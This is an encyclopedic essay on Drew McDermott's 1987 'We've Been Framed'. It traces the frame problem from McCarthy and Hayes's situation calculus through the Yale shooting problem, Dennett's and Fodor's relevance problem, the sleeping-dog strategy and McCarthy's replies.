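# Drew McDermott's "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem"

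## The frame problem before McDermott's essay, 1969 to 1986

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, published "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem" in 1987, in Zenon Pylyshyn's collection *The Robot's Dilemma*. The essay replies to philosophers, chiefly Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, who thought a technical difficulty in artificial intelligence raised a deep puzzle about how any mind could work. According to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), McDermott and fellow AI researcher Patrick Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original problem.

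The frame problem proper is the original question of how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The philosophers asked the wider question of how a thinker finds what matters to a task without examining everything it believes. The wider question is called the relevance problem here, because both have gone by the same name for decades.

### Painting and moving a block

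The frame problem grew out of logicism, the programme of building AI by writing common-sense knowledge as logical axioms and having a machine deduce what to do. In 1969 John McCarthy (a founder of AI) and Hayes described the problem in "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence". They used the situation calculus, in which each action leads from one situation to the next. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when action a happens in situation s. A fluent is a property whose value can differ between situations, such as the location of a block. Holds(f, s) means that the fluent f is true in s.

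An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* involves an object that someone paints and then moves. Let it be a block, A, which starts out red and in the house. Two effect axioms describe what the actions do, for any object x, colour c, place p and situation s:

- Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Paint(x, c), s))
- Holds(Position(x, p), Result(Move(x, p), s))

Now someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Call the starting situation S0, the situation after the painting S1, and the situation after the move S2. The painting axiom implies that A is blue in S1, and the moving axiom implies that A is in the garden in S2. The axioms do not imply that A is still blue in S2, though anyone would assume it is. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true, and under an interpretation where carrying a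 thing out of the house turns it red, both effect axioms are true but A is red in S2. The axioms don't even settle where A is in S1, because none of them rules out that painting a thing moves it.

The obvious remedy is to rule such worlds out by hand, with frame axioms, each of which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged:

- If Holds(Colour(x, c), s), then Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Move(x, p), s))
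- If Holds(Position(x, p), s), then Holds(Position(x, p), Result(Paint(x, c), s))

The block is blue in S1, so by the frame axiom for colour it is still blue in S2, and the deduction goes through.

Two extra formulas are easy to write, but the number grows quickly as actions and fluents are added. A hypothetical domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents has 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes 2 fluents, the designer needs 40 effect axioms, and each of the other 960 pairs needs a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Doubling both the actions and the fluents raises the number of effect axioms to 80 and the number of frame axioms to 3,920.

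There is no cheap way to merge them, either. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, considers a single blanket axiom to the effect that blue things stay blue, and points out that it is false in any world with paint in it. An early version of SHAKEY, a robot at the research institute SRI, could get by with checking frame axioms exhaustively, but only because its surroundings were so bare. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson tried another way out: their system assumed that nothing changes except what the definition of an action explicitly says will change. Dennett's objection is that actions have consequences nobody thought to put in the definition. If he carries a plate to the table and the definition mentions only the plate, the turkey that was on it stays behind in the kitchen. (McDermott would later defend a tactic of this family as the "sleeping-dog strategy".)

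### The law of inertia as a default

The logicists wanted to replace the 960 with one general default rule, the law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving a block does not change its colour unless the destination is a pot of paint. A designer who had not thought of the pot should be able to add it later, and the system should then no longer conclude that the block keeps its colour.

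People reason this way all the time. McCarthy's example, which Dennett quotes at length, is the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. One solver suggests walking to a bridge. Told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Nothing in the puzzle rules these out. People ordinarily assume they are unavailable without being told, but would drop that assumption at once if someone mentioned a bridge upstream.

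A nonmonotonic logic lets new information cancel earlier conclusions in this way. Philosophers had been writing about such reasoning since the 1950s. According to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, attempts to solve the frame problem led AI researchers to rediscover it around 1980, without knowing the philosophers' work. Three systems appeared in 1980. Raymond Reiter's default logic has rules of the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". McCarthy's circumscription adds an axiom that makes a chosen predicate true of as few things as possible. McDermott, who was then working within the logicist programme himself, developed the third system with Jon Doyle. Two years later, his *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982) analysed the persistence of facts as part of a logic of time.

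With a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", the law of inertia fits on one line:

- If Holds(f, s) and not Ab(f, a, s), then Holds(f, Result(a, s))

A fluent that holds before an action still holds afterward unless the action is abnormal with respect to it in that situation. The designer still lists the real changes. Circumscription then minimizes the abnormalities, and everything else should stay the same.

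### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this cure on a very small example. Steve Hanks was McDermott's colleague at Yale, hence the name that the example acquired. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and shoots. The axioms, in the notation used above, are these:

1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
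3. If Holds(Loaded, s), then Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) and Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))
4. If Holds(f, s) and not Ab(f, a, s), then Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Axiom 3 means that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that such a shot is abnormal with respect to staying alive. Axiom 4 is the law of inertia. No axiom gives waiting any effect, and Hanks and McDermott intended it to have none. Let S1, S2 and S3 be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting.

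At least one abnormality has to occur. By Axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, then by Axiom 3 the shot is abnormal with respect to Alive. If it is not, then it stopped being loaded during the wait, and by Axiom 4 the wait was abnormal with respect to Loaded. Both cases give a complete and consistent history.

| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | The one abnormality |
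|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | shooting ends Alive |
| Unintended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | waiting ends Loaded |

In the unintended history, the gun becomes unloaded on its own. This is an absurd prediction, but the history contains only one abnormality, as many as the intended history, and no history contains fewer. Circumscription therefore does not favor either history and supports only conclusions that are true in both. It implies only that the person is alive or dead after the shot.

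Logicians already knew that default rules could conflict. The standard example was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the defaults don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott did not count that against the logics, since it is hard to see what else they should conclude. The gun example is worse because everybody knows the right answer, and because the conflict is between applications of a single default rule at different times. Someone who applies the rule forwards from the earliest situation infers that the gun stays loaded through the wait and the victim dies. Someone who works backwards from the end first assumes that the victim is still alive after the shot, then infers that the gun was not loaded, and so has to conclude that it became unloaded during the wait.

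Hanks and McDermott got the same pair of histories when they recast the example in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with a different logic of time. They concluded that people want the history in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a criterion that Yoav Shoham had named chronological minimality. None of the three logics, as published, could express it. Two new proposals could, one by Shoham and one by Vladimir Lifschitz, whose "pointwise" circumscription lets the user minimise earlier abnormalities first. Hanks and McDermott were still dissatisfied. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general addition to ordinary logic, but now somebody had to know which conclusions were right and then build a special axiom to produce them. In their view, the criterion about time was the real theory, and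 the axiom added nothing of substance. They described the earlier claim that circumscription solved the frame problem as "wishful thinking".

McCarthy had seen an earlier version of the argument and thought it went too far. In January 1986 his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* included a message to Hanks and McDermott. He granted that they had raised important problems for AI, but was surprised that they were so pessimistic about logic in general on so little evidence. He thought all three logics might cope if given better axioms, such as ones that treat causes as things in their own right. A definite negative result, he wrote, would need some general property of the reasoning that systems based on logic lack. He added that the field had found such a property once before, when it discovered that it needed nonmonotonicity.

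McCarthy was right on that point. Four axioms that give the wrong result in three logics do not show that all axioms will, and repairs came quickly. *The Logic of Persistence*, by Kautz, got the intended result from a generalised form of circumscription, and later logicians found other repairs. The complaint about decoration is harder to answer, because it applies even to repairs that work. The logic has not done the common-sense reasoning if a person must first work out what follows from loading, waiting and shooting, and then adjust the logic until it agrees.

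### Dennett's three robots

While logicians were working on problems about guns and blocks, philosophers had picked up the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first significant mention in the philosophical literature was in 1978, when Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them as it acts so that they remain "roughly faithful to the world". His question did not mention axioms. "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) made the puzzle famous with a story about three robots.

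The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to work out a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So the designers build R2D1, which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and that it lists each one as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

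R1 overlooks a consequence it knew enough to foresee, as in the turkey and plate example. R1D1 can't tell which consequences are worth deducing. R2D1 can, but it checks every consequence for relevance, so the sorting takes as long as the thinking it was supposed to save. Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and he doubted that a deductive system could do this. He cited an argument by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, that axioms can only permit inferences. A deductive system with added axioms about relevance would therefore still derive all the useless theorems, along with new ones stating that they are useless.

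Dennett called the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" and thought generations of philosophers had missed it because they never had to say how thinking gets done. Hume could explain that a child spanked for taking cookies connects the idea of cookies with the idea of pain and so avoids the jar, but he did not have to build anything in which one idea would lead to the appropriate next one. An AI programmer starts with a machine that contains no knowledge, and must put in even the fact that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle.

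Dennett argued that the frame problem was not just the old problem of induction, of what one may infer about the future from the past. He supposed that R1D1 had perfect knowledge of the probability of every effect it could detect, such as a 0.7864 probability that the wagon's wheels would make an audible noise, a 0.999996 probability that no live elephants would be in the room, and a 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on the moving wagon. R1D1 would then have nothing left to learn by induction, but it would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time ran out.

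Dennett acknowledged that McCarthy and Hayes had used the term "frame problem" for a narrow problem about representation, whereas he meant what Hayes had called "the whole pudding". He argued that solving the narrow problem might simply move the difficulty elsewhere. He also doubted the new nonmonotonic logics, including McDermott and Doyle's. He coined the term "cognitive wheel" for a design element in a theory of thinking that may be excellent engineering but is thoroughly unlike anything in biology, as wheels are unlike legs. He suspected that every current proposal for dealing with the frame problem consisted of such wheels and would shed no light on how people manage. This is a criticism of AI as psychology, and it leaves open whether a robot built that way would work.

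Dennett thought AI deserved credit for discovering the frame problem, which he considered everyone's problem. He remarked that Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, by contrast, were tempted to call it AI's cause of death. His imaginary robots show how three designs would go wrong. He said he had no solution, but he did not claim to have proved that a fourth design must also go wrong.

### Fodor's question and isotropy

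Fodor had reason to think that the difficulty was more than a matter of design. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asked, as a roboticist would, how the machine's program is to "determine which beliefs the robot ought to re-evaluate" once it has embarked on some course of action. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the temperature of the room. If a spoon was in the cup, it has to update its belief about the spoon too. A simple robot could check all its beliefs one by one after every movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person could hardly do that.

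This is the relevance problem, and it is only loosely related to the painted block problem. Fodor's question does not depend on formal logic and is not especially about what actions leave unchanged. A notation that stated the law of inertia perfectly would let the robot keep every belief that its action had not affected, but the robot would still have to discover that its action had affected the spoon.

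Fodor's pessimism rested on his theory of the mind's architecture. He held that perception is carried out by modules, special-purpose systems that are "informationally encapsulated", meaning they can draw on only a limited part of what the person knows. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) cites as evidence the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the knowledge does not reach the visual system. Central thought, by contrast, is not encapsulated. A chess player's move can depend on the rules, the state of the board, what she believes about her opponent's beliefs, and whether she wants to win at all. Fodor compared this kind of thought to science, where evidence for a theory may come from a field that nobody had connected with it. He used the term isotropy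 to mean that any belief could turn out to bear on any other.

If central thought is isotropic, no one can list in advance the beliefs that a robot should check after a given action. The robot has to work out for itself which of its beliefs to look up, and isotropy makes this difficult. As the encyclopedia points out, search engines show that a process with access to everything need not be slow. An index finds the pages that mention both bananas and mandolins, among billions, in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of searching for those words.

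Fodor did not expect an answer soon. Near the start of *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he promised some "depressed remarks" on the processes that are probably not modular, such as thought and the fixation of belief. He wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on these, perhaps precisely because they are not modular.

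## McDermott's argument in 1987

McDermott had once expected logic to solve the frame problem. McCarthy mentioned McDermott's view at the time in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, his February 1985 comments on Dennett's essay. McDermott distinguished a narrow frame problem, which suitable nonmonotonic reasoning would eliminate, from a more general difficulty that he called the "prediction problem". McCarthy agreed about the narrow problem and liked the name for the general one.

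McDermott soon lost confidence in the logical solution, but he kept the distinction. The gun example he published with Hanks in 1986 counted against the nonmonotonic logics. By August of that year, colleagues were reading his "A Critique of Pure Reason", which *Computational Intelligence* published with replies in 1987.

### "A Critique of Pure Reason"

The "Critique" was an attack on logicism by one of its leading practitioners. Reichgelt (1987), in a review, listed Hayes, McCarthy "and indeed Drew McDermott himself" among those who had adopted the logicist position. The commentators were struck by the change of heart. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, brought up disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, though he thought McDermott "too reasonable a fellow" to have become a real enemy of logic. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, wrote that he sounded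 like a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning. They thought he should have gone further. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with his old collaborator's criticisms, but remarked that McDermott lamented having to abandon the attractions of the logicist method.

According to Doyle, McDermott was attacking the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986) gives some idea of the attack. One example was inferring why a soda cup is empty. Somebody may have drunk the soda or spilled it, and the empty cup doesn't entail either. McCarthy granted that this inference includes something other than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it too. He also objected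 to a remark that people do not prove their plans will work. He thought they do something very like that within a simplified model of the situation, although choosing the model also takes other kinds of reasoning.

McDermott considered six defences of logicism, including that deduction is an idealisation and that nonmonotonic logic would supply what ordinary logic lacked. McCarthy thought the appeal to idealisation was basically correct. He also pointed out that nonmonotonic logic was less than ten years old and that his group had already produced two new formalisms that handled the gun example. He added that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better way of doing things that "isn't just logic in disguise".

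### The four premises

McDermott's essay in *The Robot's Dilemma* appeals to a different way of doing things that was already in use. As later writers report it, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The frame problem belongs to logicism. It arises from trying to deduce that things have stayed the same.
2. Working AI programs avoid it with the sleeping-dog strategy: they update the stored facts that an action is known to change and leave the rest alone.
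3. What philosophers call the frame problem is something else, namely the general difficulty of predicting what will happen and of drawing useful inferences.
4. People also overlook consequences of what they do, so a machine does not have to catch them all.

If these are true, AI is "innocent" of the frame problem in the sense that the problem poses no special obstacle to AI programs.

### Whose problem it is

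McDermott wrote in 1987 that the frame problem is "mainly a problem for the logicist approach". McCarthy quoted this in a draft, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), without saying which paper it came from. McDermott wrote two papers that year, this essay and "AI, Logic, and the Frame Problem", so the quotation may not be from the essay, though the essay's title expresses much the same view.

The history of STRIPS, the planning system that Fikes and Nilsson built in 1971, supports McDermott's argument. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, they recall that work on QA3, an earlier logic-based program, had drawn their attention to how hard it was to specify what an action does not affect. Default logic and circumscription did not exist yet, they write, "and we did not invent them". They wanted a planner that worked, so they kept logic for describing individual states and used "ad hoc" representations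 for actions. They got rid of the frame problem by no longer describing actions in logic.

The builders of STRIPS still relied on the law of inertia. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes the sleeping-dog strategy as the assumption that most events leave most facts unchanged, and counts default logic and circumscription as versions of it. In this sense, logicists made the same assumption about the world as the builders of STRIPS. But a logicist has to state the assumption in a form from which the right conclusions follow, while a programmer only needs a procedure that behaves as if it were true. The gun example, which three logics failed to handle, is trivial for such a procedure. Loading adds "gun loaded" to the store, waiting changes nothing, and the gun is still loaded when the program gets to the shot.

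So the premise holds for the narrow problem. McCarthy conceded that it held for the AI programs of 1987, but he attributed this to their builders' lack of ambition.

### How the sleeping-dog strategy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits McDermott with naming a "computational aspect" of the frame problem, which is how a program can compute the consequences of an action without going through everything the action leaves unchanged. According to the encyclopedia, most symbolic AI programs do this with some variant of the sleeping-dog strategy.

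Take an invented kitchen robot whose program stores 1,000 facts. In a STRIPS-style program, the designer gives each action a list of preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. The robot can carry a cup from the cupboard to the table if it is at the cupboard, the cup is in the cupboard and the table is clear. The action then makes three changes:

| Delete | Add |
|---|---|
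| robot at cupboard | robot at table |
| cup in cupboard | cup on table |
| table clear | table occupied |

The program makes these replacements and does not look at the other 997 facts. If "window shut" was in the store before, it is still there, because nothing has overwritten it. McCarthy's draft compares this to an assignment statement in ordinary programming, which gives one variable a new value and leaves the others as they were.

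If the robot performs ten actions with 3 changes each, a program using the sleeping-dog strategy makes 30 updates. In the situation calculus, the program also needs a proof step to carry each unchanged fact into the next situation. Carrying 997 unchanged facts through ten actions takes 9,970 steps. If the program stored 100,000 facts, the sleeping-dog strategy would still need only 30 updates, but the proofs would take 999,970 steps.

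This comparison is somewhat unfair to logic, because a deductive program does not have to prove everything in advance. If it only needs to know whether the window is still shut at the end, it can prove that in ten steps. McCarthy thought even this proof could be shortened with axioms about whole sets of fluents. If every action in a long sequence only moves blocks, a single step should show that no block has changed colour. McCarthy's draft quotes McDermott's complaint that most steps of a proof about time go into showing "that something is still true in a given situation". Clever axioms can reduce that work, but a STRIPS-style program does not have to do it at all. It can look up an old fact as quickly after a thousand actions as after one. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, treated this "constant-time inference of non-change" as the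 standard a logical method should try to match.

McCarthy noted a drawback of the strategy. STRIPS could express only facts about a single situation and could not compare situations. Once the kitchen robot has overwritten "cup in cupboard", it cannot represent that the cup used to be there unless the designer adds some record of the past.

### A spoon in the cup

How well the strategy works depends on how complete the lists are. Suppose there is a spoon in the cup and the program has stored "spoon in cupboard", which is true while the cup is there. The robot carries the cup to the table. The designer did not think of spoons when writing the lists for this action, so the program leaves "spoon in cupboard" unchanged. The fact is now false, but the program treats it exactly like the 996 other facts that it was right to leave unchanged, so if someone asks for the spoon, the robot goes to the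 cupboard.

A program that had drawn only true conclusions could start drawing false ones when someone gave it another true statement. People in AI called this brittleness. McCarthy had described this weakness in his 1985 comments on Dennett. He wrote that most existing programs resembled STRIPS and that they worked, when they did, "because the collection of facts they are given is debugged".

The usual remedy is to store "spoon in cup" instead of the spoon's location. When the program needs the location, it can compute that the spoon is on the table because the spoon is in the cup and the cup is on the table. Carrying the cup does not change the fact that the spoon is in it, so the program can correctly leave that fact unchanged. After one update to the cup's location, the program can compute the new location of the spoon, a teabag and anything else inside. The same remedy would also work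 for Dennett's example of the turkey he left behind in the kitchen.

The work has not disappeared, however. In Schubert's example, someone moves the base of a stack of objects. The topmost object moves too, but a program may need any number of steps to find that out, depending on the height of the stack. Computing on demand at least puts this work off until somebody asks about the object. The designer also has to decide which facts to store and which to compute, and a good choice for one action may be a bad one for another. For example, if the robot turns the cup upside down, the spoon falls out and the fact "spoon in cup" becomes outdated.

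Some properties are awkward whether a program stores them or computes them. One that Schubert discusses is being next to something. As a robot crosses a room, it comes to be next to some things and stops being next to others, and it is hard to write rules that cover all these changes. A program could instead compute the relation on demand from exact coordinates for everything, but one usually doesn't have such a precise geometrical description. The sleeping-dog strategy relieves a program of reasoning about everything that stays the same, as McDermott needed it to, but it doesn't guarantee that the program has a record of everything that has changed.

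The remedy also does not help Dennett's first robot, R1, because R1 never checked where the bomb would be after the wagon left the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and a program that computed locations on demand would have given the right answer to that query.

### The prediction problem

McDermott wanted, roughly, to distinguish getting a robot to ask the right question from keeping its stored facts up to date. *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) quotes a passage from his essay about this distinction. McDermott mentions a "widely believed" view that AI faces a "special problem", often called the frame problem: how a machine could do "as well as people" at drawing every useful conclusion about a situation without drawing useless ones too.

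Dietrich and Fields present this as McDermott's own formulation of the frame problem. But the phrases "widely believed" and "often called", along with the essay's title, suggest that he was reporting a view he meant to dispute. He could hardly have denied that machines were worse than people at drawing useful inferences, so he must have been disputing the word "special". A designer who wants a robot to foresee what will happen in a kitchen has to give it a great deal of knowledge about cups, spoons and gravity, and some way to use that knowledge in time. That is hard, but not because the robot has to prove that the walls have kept their colour.

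The two problems are different, as Dennett acknowledged, but they are connected, contrary to the protest that Lormand reports. Someone has to predict what carrying a cup will change before a program can have a list of changes to make. In a STRIPS-style program, the designer makes these predictions in advance, without knowing all the circumstances in which the robot will act. Gryz gives an example based on Dennett's story. If the temperature outside the room were −100 °C, the cold would freeze the bomb, and pulling the wagon out would be safe. A designer who had listed the usual effects of moving a wagon would probably not have included that one. Lormand describes John Haugeland, another philosopher in the debate, as wondering how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. That question is about prediction, but anyone who writes lists for a sleeping-dog program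 also faces it.

Dietrich and Fields quote AI researchers who had used the term "frame problem" broadly years earlier, so philosophers did not invent that use. In 1976 Bertram Raphael defined the frame problem as that of maintaining an appropriate "informational context" at each stage of problem-solving. In 1980 Doyle wrote that people sometimes used the name for the problem of "describing and performing" the updating of beliefs efficiently. Dietrich and Fields argue that a designer's problem and a robot's problem both existed from the start, and that the designer has a problem only because the robot would otherwise get bogged down. McDermott was entitled to insist on two names, but AI researchers had helped to conflate the two problems.

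### The appeal to human error

A program that updates only the facts on its lists cannot guarantee that it has caught every change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the outstanding philosophical question is how a robot could determine that it had revised all the beliefs its action affected. Telling the robot to check only the relevant beliefs does not help much, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or reach the surface where the cup stood if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules about which facts matter in which context, but then the robot has to recognise the context. Dreyfus argued that it could do this only by picking out relevant features, which it would have to interpret in a broader context, and so on without end.

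According to the encyclopedia, McDermott answers that people make mistakes too. They often fail to foresee a consequence of their actions even though they have all the information they need to work it out. In the encyclopedia's example, a chess novice who knows the rules and can see the whole board may still move a knight and discover that she has exposed her queen. If an intelligent being had to check every consequence of its actions, nobody would count as one. So a machine may stop checking at some point, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

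This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee, because it shows that R1D1 was trying to meet a standard that people do not meet. It is a weaker answer to the demand that machines do "as well as people", because people's mistakes are not random. A person making tea might forget the spoon, but she would be unlikely to forget a bomb. A robot that overlooked as many things as she did, but at random, would soon be destroyed. McDermott's premise shows that a machine can be intelligent without catching everything, but it does not explain how people catch most of what matters, a question Fodor went on to press.

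### What "innocent" covers

AI can be innocent of the frame problem, as McDermott concludes, and still be bad at common-sense prediction. The kitchen robot may fail because its designer forgot about spoons, or because it takes too long to find the fact it needs, but neither failure comes from having to prove that thousands of things are unchanged. Nothing in the argument suggests that McDermott thought prediction was solved. He had given the problem its own name, and by 1987 he had lost faith in the most systematic programme for solving it.

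The argument also concerns programs more than minds. According to the encyclopedia, the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus do not affect AI researchers who want only better and more useful programs, rather than human-level intelligence. But Lormand writes that the philosophers' challenges "must be met somehow" by anyone who wants to understand human cognition in computational terms. Dennett's suspicion of cognitive wheels also still applies, since people may not keep track of spoons with lists of facts to add and delete. Fodor wanted to know how thought works, and building a robot that always kept track of spoons would not have answered that question.

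## The first replies, from McCarthy, Fodor and others

McCarthy replied to McDermott in February 1987 in *The Frame Problem Today*, an unpublished draft for a workshop in Kansas. Most of his remarks about McDermott are in working notes that follow the main text. He cites "McDermott 1987", which could be either of McDermott's two papers on the frame problem from that year. His objections are relevant to "We've Been Framed" in either case, because he disputes that the frame problem is mainly a problem for logicists. He wrote, "I am grateful to McDermott for expressing all these misconceptions", because they gave him a reason to spell out points he had thought obvious.

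### Programs that must learn new facts

McCarthy agreed that a designer could avoid the frame problem "provided one is not very ambitious". If the actions and fluents never change, there are several ways out, and one of them stays within logic. It treats an action like an assignment statement in a programming language. Let value(f, s) be the value of fluent f in situation s, and let assign(f, v, s) be the situation that results from giving f the value v and changing nothing else. In simplified notation, two of McCarthy's axioms are these:

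- value(f, assign(f, v, s)) = v
- If g ≠ f, then value(g, assign(f, v, s)) = value(g, s)

The effect of moving an object x to a place p is then Result(Move(x, p), s) = assign(Position(x), p, s). Take block A again, which someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. The move gives Position(A) a new value. Colour(A) is a different fluent, so by the second axiom the move doesn't change its value, and A is still blue. This requires no frame axiom about moving and colour. It is more or less the sleeping-dog strategy in logical notation, and it doesn't need a nonmonotonic logic.

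The system does have to know that Colour(A) and Position(A) are different fluents. With 50 fluents there are 1,225 pairs to tell apart. McCarthy left it as an exercise to show that the number of axioms need only grow in proportion to the number of fluents. (One way is to give each fluent its own number, which takes 50 axioms, and let arithmetic do the rest.)

McCarthy was not satisfied with this method, and his reason was also his first objection to McDermott. Since 1960 he had wanted systems that could learn facts independently of one another, as people do. According to the abstract of *The Frame Problem Today*, the frame problem is most acute for a system that must accept descriptions of new kinds of events and fluents. For each new fluent, somebody has to decide whether it is primitive, meaning that actions assign values to it directly, or depends on other fluents.

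Suppose the kitchen robot learns that a table is "crowded" when there are more than five things on it. If its program stores "table crowded" as a separate fact, none of its actions has that fact on its delete list, so the program will still list the table as crowded after the robot has cleared it. A person who had just learned the word would not make this mistake.

The objection applies only to new fluents that old actions change, directly or indirectly. Other new fluents cause no trouble. If someone tells a STRIPS-style program that a cup is chipped, the program will correctly leave that fact unchanged however often it carries the cup. The programs McDermott was defending did escape the problem, as McCarthy conceded, but only because a person had fixed their vocabulary in advance. A logicist who accepted the same restriction could escape it too.

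### A thousand moves

Second, McCarthy objected to the idea that proofs of persistence are impractical. He complained that McDermott called logic inefficient without comparing it with anything specific. He had made a similar complaint in *Logic in AI* (McCarthy 1986), that McDermott left his alternatives to logic undefined. "Impractical" could mean that the proofs are hard to find or that they are necessarily long. McCarthy set aside the first possibility and argued that the proofs need not be long.

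His example is a robot that has a sequence of 1,000 actions in view and needs to know whether some fact will still be true at the end, because its next action depends on it. None of the 1,000 actions affects the fact. With ordinary frame axioms the proof takes 1,000 steps, one for each action. McCarthy's shortcut is to let the logic refer to whole sequences of actions and whole sets of fluents. If all the actions are moves of blocks, the argument goes like this:

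1. Moving a block changes only the locations of blocks.
2. If every action in a sequence changes only locations, the whole sequence changes only locations.
3. All 1,000 actions are moves of blocks, so together they change only locations.
4. Colours are not locations, so no block has changed colour.

The second line is a theorem that needs proving only once. An empty sequence of actions changes nothing, and adding a move to a sequence that has changed only locations cannot change a colour. The system can then conclude in one step that the whole sequence leaves colours unchanged, and that step is no longer for a million moves than for ten. In earlier notes for *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy mentions the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and nobody checks each move to make sure the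 disks keep their colours.

The third line may take some work to establish. McCarthy acknowledged that the proof could still need 1,000 steps if the system had to consider each action separately. The proof is short when the system already knows that every action in the plan is a move, as it would if the plan came from a procedure that can only move disks.

McCarthy expected critics to call such axioms ad hoc, written by someone who already knew what they wanted to prove. Hanks and McDermott had made a similar complaint about repairs to the gun example. McCarthy instead proposed a general rule that a logic that can refer to objects of some type should also be able to refer to sets and sequences of those objects, and to concepts of them. He conceded that this was more than anyone had yet put into an AI program, or even into a set of axioms for AI.

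He also predicted that somebody would prove a "damnfool complexity theorem". If the effects of actions follow no pattern, and each effect also depends on the current value of every fluent, there are no natural classes, such as moves and locations, to generalise about. The only way to prove that a sequence of actions leaves a fluent unchanged may then be to trace every fluent through every action. McCarthy was not worried, because people could not easily work out the answer in such a world either. McDermott likewise appeals to human error to argue that a machine does not have to do what people cannot.

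McCarthy's argument shows that proofs of persistence need not be long. It does not help with the spoon in the cup, because the first line of the proof is as fallible as any list of changes in STRIPS. For example, the line is false if someone moves a block into a pot of paint. A logical system would also still have to find the short proof.

### Hamlet's problem

McCarthy still used "frame problem" in his 1969 sense, but Fodor meant something much bigger. Dietrich and Fields quote his essay in *The Robot's Dilemma*, "Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres", which equates the frame problem with "the problem of how the cognitive mind works". According to Sperber and Wilson's *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), he thought the problem was "too important to leave it to the hackers".

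Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. Deise (2008) quotes the passage in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*. The engineer wants a device that can draw on any of its beliefs when it forms a new one, but that also succeeds in "fixing a belief or two from time to time". If the engineer cuts off the search for evidence at an arbitrary point, the device may miss the belief that mattered. Without a cut-off, it gets stuck, as Hamlet did. Fodor asked for a nonarbitrary way to limit the search, and said that if he knew of one he would have solved the frame problem.

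This is a problem for the sleeping-dog strategy, because a program can safely leave its other facts alone only after it or its designer has found all the ones that changed. McDermott correctly replies that people also miss things, but that doesn't explain why a machine should stop searching at one point rather than another.

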